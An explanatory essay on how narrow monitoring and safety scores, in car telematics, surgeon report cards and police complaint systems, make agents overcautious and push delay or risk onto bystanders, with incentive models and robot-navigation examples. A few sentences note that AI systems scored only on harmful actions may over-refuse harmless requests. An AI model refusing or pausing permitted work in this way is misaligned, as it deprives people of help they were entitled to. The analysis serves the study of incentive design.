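# When monitoring makes an agent overcautious and pushes costs onto bystanders

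## How agents are scored for safety, and who else bears the cost

Continuous safety scoring means recording what a driver, a vehicle or an AI system does, turning the record into a number, and using that number to set payments or permissions. The most familiar case is usage-based car insurance, where the price of a policy depends partly on how the customer drives. A plug-in device, the car's own sensors or a phone collects this driving data, which is called telematics.

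A driver with such a device approaches a traffic light at 35 mph with another car close behind. The light turns yellow when she is 100 feet from the line. Ignoring her reaction time, she has to lose about 9 mph every second to stop in that distance, and her insurer counts anything above 7 mph per second as a hard brake. She can stop anyway, accept the mark on her record, and hope that the driver behind reacts in time. She can drive through the junction, which keeps her record clean but puts any pedestrian about to cross at some risk. Or she can learn from earlier marks and start slowing on the approach to every green light. Then the hard stops disappear, but the driver behind loses a few seconds at each junction and sometimes a whole cycle of the lights. Her score includes hard stops but not the pedestrian's risk or the other driver's lost time.

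### From sensor to premium

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) describes a typical programme that a large US insurer offered to new customers. Those who opted in plugged a small device into their car and drove with it for up to six months. The insurer told them what counted against them (high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking) but not how much each counted. The device could beep when it recorded a punishable event. At the end, the insurer reduced the record to a single score and used it to adjust the renewal price. The average discount was about 7%, but some drivers paid a surcharge.

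The scoring system has four parts: a sensor, a threshold for counting motion as an event, a formula that turns events into a score, and a consequence. Insurers set similar thresholds. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* defines a hard brake as a loss of about 7 mph in one second. Tesla, which insures some of the cars it makes, uses a threshold of 0.3g, or 6.7 mph in one second, according to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

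Most insurers keep the formula to themselves. Tesla prints its own, and Tesla's *Safety Score* gives version 3.0. The formula first predicts collisions per million miles. It starts from a base rate of 0.328 and multiplies that by a factor for each kind of bad driving, so that every percentage point of hard braking, for example, multiplies the prediction by 1.259. It then converts the prediction into a score:

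Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions per million miles

A driver who shows none of the scored behaviours in a day gets 100. The table shows how many points a driver loses for one percentage point of each behaviour. The definitions come from version 2.2, and the point values come from the version 3.0 formula.

| Factor | What the car measures | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking | Time slowing at over 0.3g, as a share of time slowing at over 0.1g | 4.9 |
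| Excessive speeding | Share of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than the car ahead | 0.7 |
| Late-night driving | Share of driving time between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., weighted by hour | 0.6 |
| Unbuckled driving | Share of time above 10 mph without a seatbelt | 0.2 |
| Aggressive turning | Time turning at over 0.4g, as a share of time turning at over 0.2g | 0.1 |
| Unsafe following | Time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, as a share of time less than 3 seconds behind it | 0.04 |

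The score also drops by a flat amount, about 3.4 points, if the car shuts off its self-driving features because the driver stopped paying attention. The percentages have different denominators, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a driver who watches the score will quickly learn to care most about braking.

A driver's score can change what they pay for insurance. Tesla lowers the monthly premium as the score rises. DeLong's *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance* (2025) lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers as insurers that raise prices for poor scores, while State Farm, USAA and some others say they only give discounts. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers 16 insurers and found that about 13% of their policies were in a telematics programme in 2023. All 16 process the data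 automatically, and nine score drivers from 0 to 100. Among policies whose price the data could change, about 24% became more expensive at renewal because of it and 31% became cheaper.

### What a narrow score leaves out

A narrow score counts some harms, usually those that someone can trace to the agent, and leaves out others. Tesla's formula is narrow because it predicts collisions but doesn't count anyone's lost time. The Maryland regulator's list of what insurers collect is only a general one, but it has 46 items, including altitude, battery level and the type of phone, and none of them describes the car behind the monitored one.

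Insurance claims are narrow too, because of how insurers assign fault. Liability cover pays for harm to others in crashes for which the policyholder is at least partly responsible. Under Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990), when one car hits the back of another in the same lane, the driver behind is 100% at fault and the driver in front is not at fault, whether stopped or moving forward. The insurer must disregard the circumstances, including weather, visibility and what pedestrians were doing. Even in a chain of three moving cars, the driver in front is not at fault. Under rules like these, when a needless stop leads to a rear-end crash, the claim is attributed to the driver behind.

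The follower in that crash is a bystander, which here means anyone affected by the agent's conduct other than the agent, its user and the party that scores it. The damage to his car is an external cost, meaning a risk, delay or loss that falls on bystanders and does not enter the agent's score or payoff. The driver in front has her own reasons to avoid being hit, because she could be injured and her car damaged. The external cost includes only the harm from the crash that she does not bear.

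A narrow score can still be good for bystanders. A penalty for hard braking alone probably helps the car behind, because its driver cannot react in time to an abrupt stop. Problems are more likely to come from precautions that protect others but that no sensor detects. Shavell (2005) makes the same point about courts in *Liability for Accidents*. If a court cannot observe some part of a driver's care, such as how often she checks the rear-view mirror, it cannot include that part in the standard of care. A driver judged by that standard then has too little reason to check the mirror, even though that is the precaution that matters most to the car behind.

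Scores are also sometimes wrong about the behavior they do measure. A false positive is a safe action that the monitor flags or blocks as dangerous. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*, a driver describes stopping quickly for a badly timed yellow light and getting 97 for the day instead of 100. Tesla later exempted hard braking at yellow lights, but only on cars with a newer computer, and only when the cameras detect the light, so a driver still loses points if fog or a truck hides it.

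### When caution is too much

An agent can stop often, and mostly for nothing, without being overcautious. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives an example from evolutionary medicine, in which an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack is the equivalent of losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. An animal that runs at exactly that threshold is right to run each time, even though there is no lion 99 times out of 100.

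In Shavell's model, *x* is what someone spends on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The right level of care minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. But *x* includes only the cost to the person taking care, and a driver who crawls up to every green light delays other people as well as herself. If *e(x)* is the cost of her care to bystanders, the sum to minimise becomes *x + e(x) + p(x)h*. When *e(x)* grows with care, the best level of care is lower than the one she would choose by counting only her own costs and the expected harm from an accident.

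Nesse's numbers illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose that each flight also panics the rest of the herd, which burns another 400 calories. Running now uses 500 calories in total and is worth it only above a 5% chance of a lion. An animal that counts only its own calories still runs at 1%. Overcaution means stopping, delaying or declining when acting would have had the lower expected loss, counting everyone, so the animal's flights between 1% and 5% are overcautious. Its flights at 6% are not, although 94% of them are false alarms. If a flight also warns the others of a real lion, its benefit grows and the threshold falls, so watching how jumpy the animal is can't settle whether it is overcautious.

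These quantities are hard to obtain for a real driver or machine. Researchers mostly have to use counts of crashes or minutes of delay, each of which captures only part of the total.

### How the cost reaches other people

Monitoring can push costs onto bystanders by putting them at greater risk. Red-light cameras give drivers a reason to brake hard when in doubt, whereas telematics devices discourage hard braking. ABA Journal's *Traffic Cameras Mean More Rear-Enders* reports a study, co-authored by the Federal Highway Administration, that found 12% more rear-end crashes at Northern Virginia intersections with such cameras. This suggests that a driver trying to avoid a ticket can endanger the car behind, but it doesn't show whether the cameras did more harm than good, because the figure leaves out any crashes they prevented between cars crossing the intersection.

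Delay is more common and much less visible, because it seldom leads to an insurance claim or a police report. It includes the few seconds lost at each green light in the opening example and the queue behind a driverless car that has stopped in a traffic lane. If an ambulance is in that queue, the delay becomes a risk.

An agent can also stay safe by withholding help. Suppose a neighbour needs a lift to hospital in the middle of the night. Under version 2.2 of Tesla's score, half an hour of driving between 2 and 3 a.m. lowers an otherwise perfect day's score from 100 to about 87 if it makes up half of the day's driving. Tesla averages the score over up to 30 days, so the lasting effect is smaller, but a driver who refuses the neighbour loses no points at all. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, finds the same pattern in government regulation, and separates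 the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risks" that it creates. For example, a ban on asbestos might prevent cancers but also cause deaths on the road by taking away an ideal lining for car brakes. Wiener does not vouch for every example, but argues that one capable decision-maker who felt all the consequences could presumably weigh them sensibly, and that countervailing risks get out of hand when responsibility is split among specialists who each watch one hazard. An agent judged by a narrow score is in the same position as one of these specialists.

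AI systems have this problem because developers can automatically log and score every message, command and refusal they produce. If the score counts harmful actions but not the harm from needless refusals and pauses, a system trained or selected on it may refuse and pause too often, to the detriment of people who never appear in the log.

### Caution in one place, recklessness in another

Monitoring can also make an agent less careful. In displacement, an agent shifts risky conduct from a monitored dimension to an unmonitored one. This is easy to confuse with overcaution because bystanders may bear the consequences of both. The driver who goes through the yellow light to avoid a hard-braking mark is taking more risk, even though her score makes her look cautious. When Tesla introduced its score in 2021, Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quoted a driver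 who said he was raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light. This is a single remark and may have been partly a joke, but the score at that time did penalise hard braking and did not count speeding. Tesla has since added speeding, but version 3.0 gives a flat 100 to every mile driven with Tesla's driving software engaged, so a hard stop by the software doesn't lower the owner's score.

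Speed cameras provide better evidence. Drivers slow down near a visible camera and speed up once they are past it, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. Marciano et al. (2015) cite two studies in which average speeds 500 metres after the camera had returned to the level measured 500 metres before it. In one of them, about 80% of drivers were over the limit at that point. The sudden slowing can also cause rear-end crashes. Even so, cameras can substantially reduce collisions overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hidden Cameras Make Safer Drivers*.

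Studies of a monitored agent need to establish separately whether it became more cautious, whether other people were worse off as a result, and whether the monitoring was the cause. Drivers who brake earlier and more gently have become more cautious, but they may well have made the road safer for everyone behind them. A driverless car that blocks a street clearly delays other people, but it may have stopped because its software could not interpret the scene, and would have done so without monitoring. Among insured drivers, the cause is hard to isolate because safer drivers are more likely to sign up for monitoring, as Jin and Vasserman found. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would therefore show a difference even if the device changed nothing.

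## The case that narrow scoring makes agents overcautious at others' expense

An agent can become overcautious under a narrow score just by responding to it sensibly. Suppose it has to choose between acting and declining. If it acts, it gains *r*, but with probability *p* it causes harm and its scorer charges it *C*. If it declines, it loses nothing, but bystanders lose *d*. The agent does better by acting as long as

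*pC < r*

If *C* is also the true size of the harm, then an agent that counted everyone would act as long as

*pC < r + d*

Let *r* = 1, *C* = 100 and *d* = 4. The agent declines anything with more than a 1% risk of harm, although it should accept risks of up to 5%. At a risk of 3%, for example, acting has an expected harm of 3 and a gain of 1, for a net loss of 2, while bystanders lose 4 if the agent declines. The waste is greatest for the safest tasks it declines, those just above 1%, where bystanders lose 4 and nobody gains anything in return. It shrinks to zero at 5%.

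A heavier penalty makes this worse. If the scorer doubles the penalty to 200 while the harm stays at 100, the agent stops acting once the chance of harm reaches 0.5%. False positives can do even more damage. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of safe actions, with a penalty of 100 each, the agent loses 2 on average and gains only 1 from even a perfectly safe action, so it never acts. Researchers call the AI version of this over-refusal, where a system declines harmless requests.

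### Rewards on one task, effort on another

In most work, people divide their attention among several tasks, and a score usually covers only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do about this. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

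In the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer sees only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*², and pays a wage of *αx* + *β*. Here *β* is a fixed sum and *α* is the reward for each unit of measured performance. The employer's benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), the worker's private cost of effort is *c*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and *ρ* is the worker's dislike of risk. When the worker does some of both tasks, the best reward is

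*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *c*₁₂/*c*₂₂) / (1 + *ρσ*² · (*c*₁₁ − *c*₁₂²/*c*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and *c*₁₂ is how much harder each task gets with extra effort on the other. The ratio *c*₁₂/*c*₂₂ is therefore the unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort she adds. The numerator is the benefit of more measured work minus the value of what she drops, and the denominator reduces the reward because a larger reward exposes her to more luck.

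Suppose that *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 2 and the worker drops half a unit of unmeasured effort for each unit of measured effort she adds. The numerator is then zero, and the employer should offer no reward, however accurate the measurement. But if *c*₁₂ is negative, the tasks help each other, and rewarding one increases effort on both. For example, a teacher whose pupils learn to write by practising grammar faces little trade-off between teaching grammar and teaching writing.

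To apply this to safety, let the measured task be avoiding harm that someone can trace to the agent, and let the unmeasured task be getting things done for other people. The employer in the model benefits from the unmeasured task and so has a reason to weaken the reward. But an insurer loses nothing when its customer holds up the car behind, so it sets *B*₂ to zero. In the example above, it chooses a strong reward when the best choice is no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also write that an agent who owns the equipment he works with, and so bears its loss in value, may "use the asset too cautiously" unless his contract rewards output strongly enough.

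They also discuss related work by the economist George Baker, who published it as *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* in 1992. In Baker's model there is only one kind of effort, but its effect on the score and its true value vary from one situation to the next. Let *m* be the amount by which a unit of effort raises the score in a given situation, *v* its true value there, and *b* the reward per point. If *e* units of effort cost the agent *e*²/2, she chooses *e* = *bm*, whereas the ideal is *e* = *v*. The best single reward is

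*b* = E[*vm*] / E[*m*²]

where E is the average over situations.

Suppose a driver meets two situations equally often. Slowing down early is worth 1 at a school crossing and 0 at an empty junction, after counting the delay to the cars behind her, but it raises her score by 1 in both. The best reward per point is then ½, and she slows half as much as she should at the school and too much at the junction. Raising the reward improves her driving at the school but worsens it at the junction, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a score that distinguishes the two situations would get both right.

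### Heart surgeons and the patients they decline

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. A surgeon who operated on a very sick patient then risked adding a death to her public record, but a patient she declined never entered that record, whatever happened to him afterwards.

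In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to test whether surgeons turned such patients away. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Their data covered 1.77 million heart attack patients and almost a million bypass patients, and they judged how sick each patient was by how much hospitals had spent on them in the year before. Earlier studies had looked only at patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons don't control who is in that group.

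The table shows how average hospital spending in the year before admission changed between 1990 and 1994. A fall means the group became healthier.

| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All with a heart attack | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| All having bypass surgery | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two reporting states shifted towards operating on healthier patients. In the full analysis, bypass patients there became about 4% to 5% less sick relative to other states.

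The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. For sicker patients, the bypass rate hardly changed relative to the rest of the country, but it fell by about 1 point relative to the three neighbouring states. Their angioplasty rate, for a procedure in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon, fell by 1.5 to 2 points in both comparisons, from a base of 8.8%. The report cards did not cover angioplasty, so its decline means doctors weren't simply replacing a scored procedure with an unscored one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures on sick patients.

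The rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more among these sicker patients than among healthier ones, and the rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points more. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points if the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but did not rise significantly if they took effect in 1991. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

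This is good evidence that scoring made doctors more cautious, and fairly good evidence that it harmed others. The evidence that the caution caused the harm is weaker. Readmissions among sicker patients rose by more than angioplasties fell, so missed angioplasties can't fully explain the rise. Dranove and colleagues attribute the rest to delays and changes in practice, but they observed only the delays. Only two states had these report cards, so something else that happened in both could also have played a part, although the main results held when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in those states. One benefit was that sicker heart attack patients increasingly ended up at teaching hospitals, which may well have been better at treating them.

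The scores showed none of the harm. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, they found that mortality within a year of admission had fallen by about 1 percentage point. They argue that it fell because surgeons operated on healthier people, not because care improved.

Later work on a different procedure found the same caution but not the same harm. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) examined Medicare patients with heart attacks. Percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) covers procedures, such as angioplasty, that open a heart artery through a thin tube. Doctors in three states that published PCI results used it less than doctors in seven nearby states that did not. The gap was widest for the patients at highest risk, according to NEJM's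 *PCI Utilization Lower in States with Public Reporting of Outcomes* (2012), but overall mortality was no different. MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes* adds that use fell within one state after it began publishing results, which makes it less likely that the gap merely reflected existing differences between the states.

If doctors did fewer procedures and deaths did not rise, some of the skipped procedures may have been unnecessary, and skipping those was not overcautious. Deaths among the few patients who needed the procedure may also have been too rare to show up in the average, or better care for others may have offset them. I would not count the study as evidence that the doctors' caution harmed patients.

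Reviews of the wider literature also reach mixed conclusions. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, report that pooled studies mostly favour publication, which may reduce mortality, but differ too much to support a firm conclusion. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, find modest improvements in some outcomes but also a tendency to avoid high-risk cases.

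### Why risk adjustment doesn't settle the matter

New York and Pennsylvania already adjusted their figures for how sick the patients were. If a statistician expects one in five patients of a certain kind to die, a surgeon who loses one in five of them should look average after a fair adjustment, so she should have no reason to turn them away. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why doctors might select patients despite the adjustment.

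A surgeon can see risks that are missing from the statistician's data. The database may list two patients as diabetic, while the surgeon can tell that one is much frailer. She can improve her adjusted score by declining that patient, without becoming better at surgery.

Doctors can also benefit from selecting patients even when the statistician has the same information they do. A weak surgeon's results probably differ most from a strong surgeon's on difficult cases. If she takes only easy ones, her results will be close to those of her better colleagues, and it will be hard to tell them apart from the report card.

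Even if risk adjustment is perfect on average, luck can give surgeons a reason to avoid sicker patients. Compare a patient who has a 20% chance of dying with one who has a 2% chance. Neither is expected to change the surgeon's adjusted score, but each adds variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of death. The sicker patient therefore adds about eight times as much variance (0.16 versus 0.02). Surgeons do few enough operations that one or two unlucky deaths can move them a long way down a ranking, so a surgeon who fears being last more than she wants to be first will prefer the healthier patient.

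Better data would help with the first of these problems but do little about luck. Surgeons' accounts suggest the concern is real. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said that it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Surgeons who dislike report cards have some reason to exaggerate, but the cardiologists were describing other people's behaviour, and their answers match the pattern in the Medicare data.

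### Police officers who drove past

While surgeons decline patients one at a time, police officers can withdraw from most of their work, as Prendergast (2021) found in Los Angeles in *Drive and Wave*. In the late 1990s, members of an anti-gang squad in the city's Rampart area turned out to have committed serious crimes, and the police department responded in 1998 by investigating every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department removed 60 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.

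Even a baseless complaint could stall an officer's career, because officers could not be promoted or transferred while an investigation was open, and investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. Many also believed that gang members were coordinating complaints against effective officers. Residents complained that officers now cruised down the street without getting out of their cars, which the police themselves called "drive and wave".

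By 2002 arrests per reported crime had fallen by 40%. That November the department, which had a huge backlog, let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Upheld complaints fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006, and arrests per crime returned to their 1998 level.

The case that oversight caused this is strong. The county sheriff's department polices neighbouring areas and did not change its rules, and its arrest rate varied by no more than 4%. The rate was broadly as stable even at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by city police territory. A scandal can change how the public treats the police, which makes the fall after 1998 harder to interpret. But the city police made the 2002 change to clear a backlog and did not publicise it, so the recovery is difficult to explain by anything other than oversight.

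Prendergast's model has the same structure as the threshold model. Let *g* be what an officer personally gains from pursuing a suspect lawfully, after subtracting the effort, and let Δ be the penalty for an upheld complaint. With probability 1 − *φ*, a lawful encounter gets out of hand or an investigator misjudges it. In that case the suspect's complaint leads to a penalty with probability *s*. If the officer does nothing, the victim's complaint leads to a penalty with probability *v*. He pursues the suspect lawfully, instead of driving past, when

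*g + vΔ ≥ (1 − φ)sΔ*

The right-hand side corresponds to *pC*, the expected penalty for acting. The term *vΔ* is the expected penalty for not acting, and it plays the same role as *d* in the rule that counts everyone. Suppose *g* = 1, Δ = 100, and there is a 5% chance that things go wrong and a 50% chance that the complaint then succeeds. The expected penalty for acting is 2.5, so an officer who faces no penalty for inaction drives past. A 2% chance of punishment for inaction is enough to change his mind, because 1 + 2 is more than 2.5.

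In practice *v* was close to zero. Victims seldom know whether an officer could have made an arrest, and drug offences often have no victim who would complain. Detailed records exist only from 2005. In the first quarter of that year, only 9 of 71 upheld complaints for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly.

It's less clear that the public was worse off. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in the city police's territory and stayed flat in the sheriff's. The city's homicides then fell by 35% by 2006. Prendergast believes the withdrawal contributed to the rise, but warns that homicides had been falling faster in the city than in the sheriff's territory before 1998, so the two areas were already on different trends. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

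Some people also benefited from the strict system. After the department relaxed it, officers' use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to about 869,000 in 2004. Some of the arrests that officers avoided under strict oversight may have been wrong to make, or possible only with excessive force. Prendergast therefore declines to call the withdrawal inefficient, and he does not present his results as an argument against police reform. His results show that scoring can cause a very large withdrawal, though some of it may not have been overcaution.

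### When the argument holds and when it fails

The argument holds only if an agent loses points for harm it causes by acting but not for harm it allows by declining to act. New York and Pennsylvania counted deaths only among patients who had the operation. California and Wisconsin reported deaths among everyone with a given illness, which makes it harder to improve a score by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors in those two states changed how much they operated or on whom, and heart failure rates there fell by 0.6 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the California and Wisconsin reports used cruder data and may have had little influence.

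The agent also needs discretion over whether to act. Surgeons can turn down most bypass operations because they are elective, but a hospital can hardly refuse someone who arrives with a heart attack. Los Angeles officers told a review panel that they would respond to radio calls and do no more than they had to. Drug arrests, which often depend on what an officer notices himself, fell by about 45%. But arrests for other crimes fell nearly as much, so officers apparently have plenty of discretion even after they answer a call. If an agent has discretion over something else, the result may be displacement instead, as when a trucker drives faster because his logging device limits his hours.

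Finally, the harm from declining has to fall outside both the score and the agent's other motives. Many surgeons and drivers care about the people they affect, and some fear for their reputation if they refuse too often. If an agent weights the bystanders' loss by *k*, between 0 and 1, it acts when *pC < r + kd*. In the opening example, an agent that cares half as much about bystanders as about itself accepts risks of up to 3%, which halves the gap. The effect also depends on how much the agent has at stake in the score. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), doctors seem to select patients when report cards are public, and have less reason to when they are private.

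Even when all of these conditions hold, a narrow score may not produce overcaution, because the agent may have been too reckless without it. In the opening example, an agent that is charged only 20 for a harm of 100 accepts risks of up to 5%, which is the right limit. If it is charged 10, it accepts risks of up to 10%. A scorer who then doubles the charge to 20 lowers the total loss, but leaves the agent and the bystanders it now declines to help worse off.

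*d* can also be negative, because some caution helps bystanders, as when braking early and gently helps the car behind. If bystanders gain 0.5 whenever the agent holds back, then *d* is −0.5, and the agent should stop acting once the risk reaches 0.5%. Under the same narrow score, it keeps acting until the risk reaches 1%, so it is not cautious enough.

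## The case that monitoring protects bystanders and that hesitation has other causes

If careful driving usually helps the people nearby, a score that makes drivers more careful helps them too, even if it counts only the insurer's costs. Some economists and lawyers go further and argue that insurers monitor too little. Roboticists point out that machines hesitate in crowds for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Hesitation itself can also be defended, because people can recover from a delay but not from a death.

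### Costs that drivers impose without paying

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a car that had a green light, causing $5,000 of damage to each car. Only one driver was negligent, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. Each driver's decision to drive therefore added $10,000 to the total damage, but drivers pay only $5,000 on average, through premiums or out of pocket. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, start from an example like this and estimate how much an extra driver costs everyone else.

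In their basic model, a car's expected accident cost per year is

*a* = *c*₁ + *c*₂*D*

where *D* is traffic density, the number of vehicles that pass a point on a typical lane in a year. The constant *c*₁ covers accidents with one car, and *c*₂*D* covers collisions between two. An extra driver raises *D* only slightly, but does so for everybody, and the cost to all other drivers together comes to about *c*₂*D* a year.

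Edlin and Karaca-Mandic used data on premiums and insurers' payouts in each US state from 1987 to 1995, and looked at changes within states so that lasting differences in road quality would not distort the result. One version of their model gives a *c*₂ of 0.0019. The average state had a density of about 319,000 in 1995, so an extra driver there cost others about $607 a year, nearly as much as the average premium of $619. In California the figure was between $1,725 and $3,239, depending on the model. In North Dakota, where traffic is sparse, it was about $10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

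These estimates are about how much people drive, not how carefully. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic accept that liability rules can give drivers enough reason to take care, so the case for scoring needs a further argument. In the red-light crash, the driver with the green light might have prevented the collision by looking both ways. But if the at-fault driver's insurer pays, her own insurer saves little by encouraging her to look. Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, found fewer vehicles in fatal accidents where more insurers offered telematics programmes. They conclude that insurers may provide too little monitoring, because neither insurers nor their customers bear the full cost of a crash to other people.

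In Reimers and Shiller's model, an insurer keeps monitoring a good driver only if her extra effort costs less than it saves in claims. Otherwise it monitors her only long enough to learn that she is a good driver. Suppose driving carefully costs her $400 a year in effort and saves her insurer $300 and other people $200. The insurer stops monitoring her, although continuing would have saved $500 at a cost of $400. But if her careful driving also costs the people behind her $150 in lost time, the total cost is $550 and the insurer is right to stop. Whether insurers monitor too little therefore depends partly on the value of other people's time, which Reimers and Shiller did not measure.

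Edlin and Karaca-Mandic describe the same problem with monitoring mileage. An insurer that charges by the mile pays to check the odometer, but when its customers drive less, much of the saving goes to the people they would have hit and to those people's insurers. At the time, State Farm gave most customers who expected to drive under 7,500 miles a year a discount of only 15%, although such drivers averaged 3,600 miles and the others 13,000.

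Evidence from other countries makes the external cost look less certain. *Traffic congestion and accident externality* applies the same method to Japan and finds that an extra driver in Kyoto costs others $248 to $802, though traffic there is about as dense as in California. *A framework for assessing the marginal external accident cost of road use* uses Norwegian data and finds a large cost for heavy vehicles but a very small one for private cars, "perhaps even negative".

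*Accident externality of driving* (Tang and Van Ommeren, 2021) studied the charge for driving into central London, which cut traffic by 9.4%. Accidents fell by only 6.0%, and serious injuries and deaths rose by 6.5%. Tang and Van Ommeren estimate that each extra kilometre of driving gives other road users a safety benefit worth about £0.16, because an extra car on a congested road slows the others down and makes people more alert. A hesitant driver who holds up a busy street may protect the people she delays in the same way.

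*Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology* (Ben-Shahar, 2023) argues that resistance to tracking leads to deaths. California lets insurers use a device to count miles but not to record how their customers drive, and New York lets them use the data to lower a premium but not to raise it. Ben-Shahar calls the people behind such rules "precautionites", who guard against vague dangers to privacy and fairness without asking what harm the delay does. In effect, he accuses regulators of counting the harm a device might do but not the crashes it might prevent.

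His figure of a roughly 30% fall in fatal accidents deserves some caution. It matches Jin and Vasserman's finding that drivers became about 30% safer while monitored, but that finding is not an estimate of deaths. His figure also combines the benefit to monitored drivers with the benefit to everyone else. But even if the true effect were a third as large, only a great deal of lost time would outweigh it.

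### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A robot has to cross six metres of a busy cafeteria. It tracks each person nearby, predicts where they will go, and looks for a route that avoids them all. Suppose it knows a person's position to within 10 centimetres and their velocity to within 0.3 metres per second, each as one standard deviation. Four seconds ahead, the standard deviation of its prediction is

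√(0.1² + (0.3 × 4)²) ≈ 1.2 metres

To stay two standard deviations clear, the robot has to keep 2.4 metres away from where it expects the person to be. A circle of that radius covers 18 square metres, so the circles around a few people are enough to fill the room. Every route then looks unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a pointless detour, even though a person could walk straight through.

This is the freezing robot problem. Engineers tried to solve it by predicting each person more accurately or capping the uncertainty. But *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argues that individual prediction and its uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem".

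Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why. The robot picks the path *f*ᴿ with the lowest expected cost,

*J*(*f*ᴿ) = ∫ *c*(*f*ᴿ, *f*) *p*(*f* | *z*) d*f*

where *f* is the set of paths that people will take, *z* is what the robot has observed so far, and *c* is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. Now suppose the robot knows everyone's path exactly. The integral reduces to *c*(*f*ᴿ, *f*\*), where *f*\* is the set of known paths. Each new person adds another fixed path to the same floor, so the cost of the best remaining route rises as the crowd grows, and eventually there is no acceptable route left. Adding uncertainty only makes this worse.

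The mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed. If two people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap between them, and a robot that expects them to carry on regardless will never find one. In practice they will probably move apart as it approaches. People get through crowds by making room for each other, so the robot has to predict its own path and theirs together:

*p*(*f*ᴿ, *f* | *z*) ∝ *ψ*(*f*ᴿ, *f*) × *p*(*f*ᴿ | *z*) × *p*(*f*₁ | *z*) × … × *p*(*f*ₙ | *z*)

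The model still uses the individual predictions, but *ψ* makes collisions unlikely. It includes a factor of 1 − *α* exp(−*s*²/2*h*²) for every pair at every moment, where *s* is their distance apart, *h* sets the safety margin and *α* sets its strength. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they touch, 0.40 at a distance of *h* and 0.99 at 3*h*. Combinations of paths in which everyone adjusts their path a little therefore become more likely than ones in which somebody collides. The robot takes the first step of the most likely combination, then observes again and repeats the calculation. If someone doesn't give way, the new observations outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes round them.

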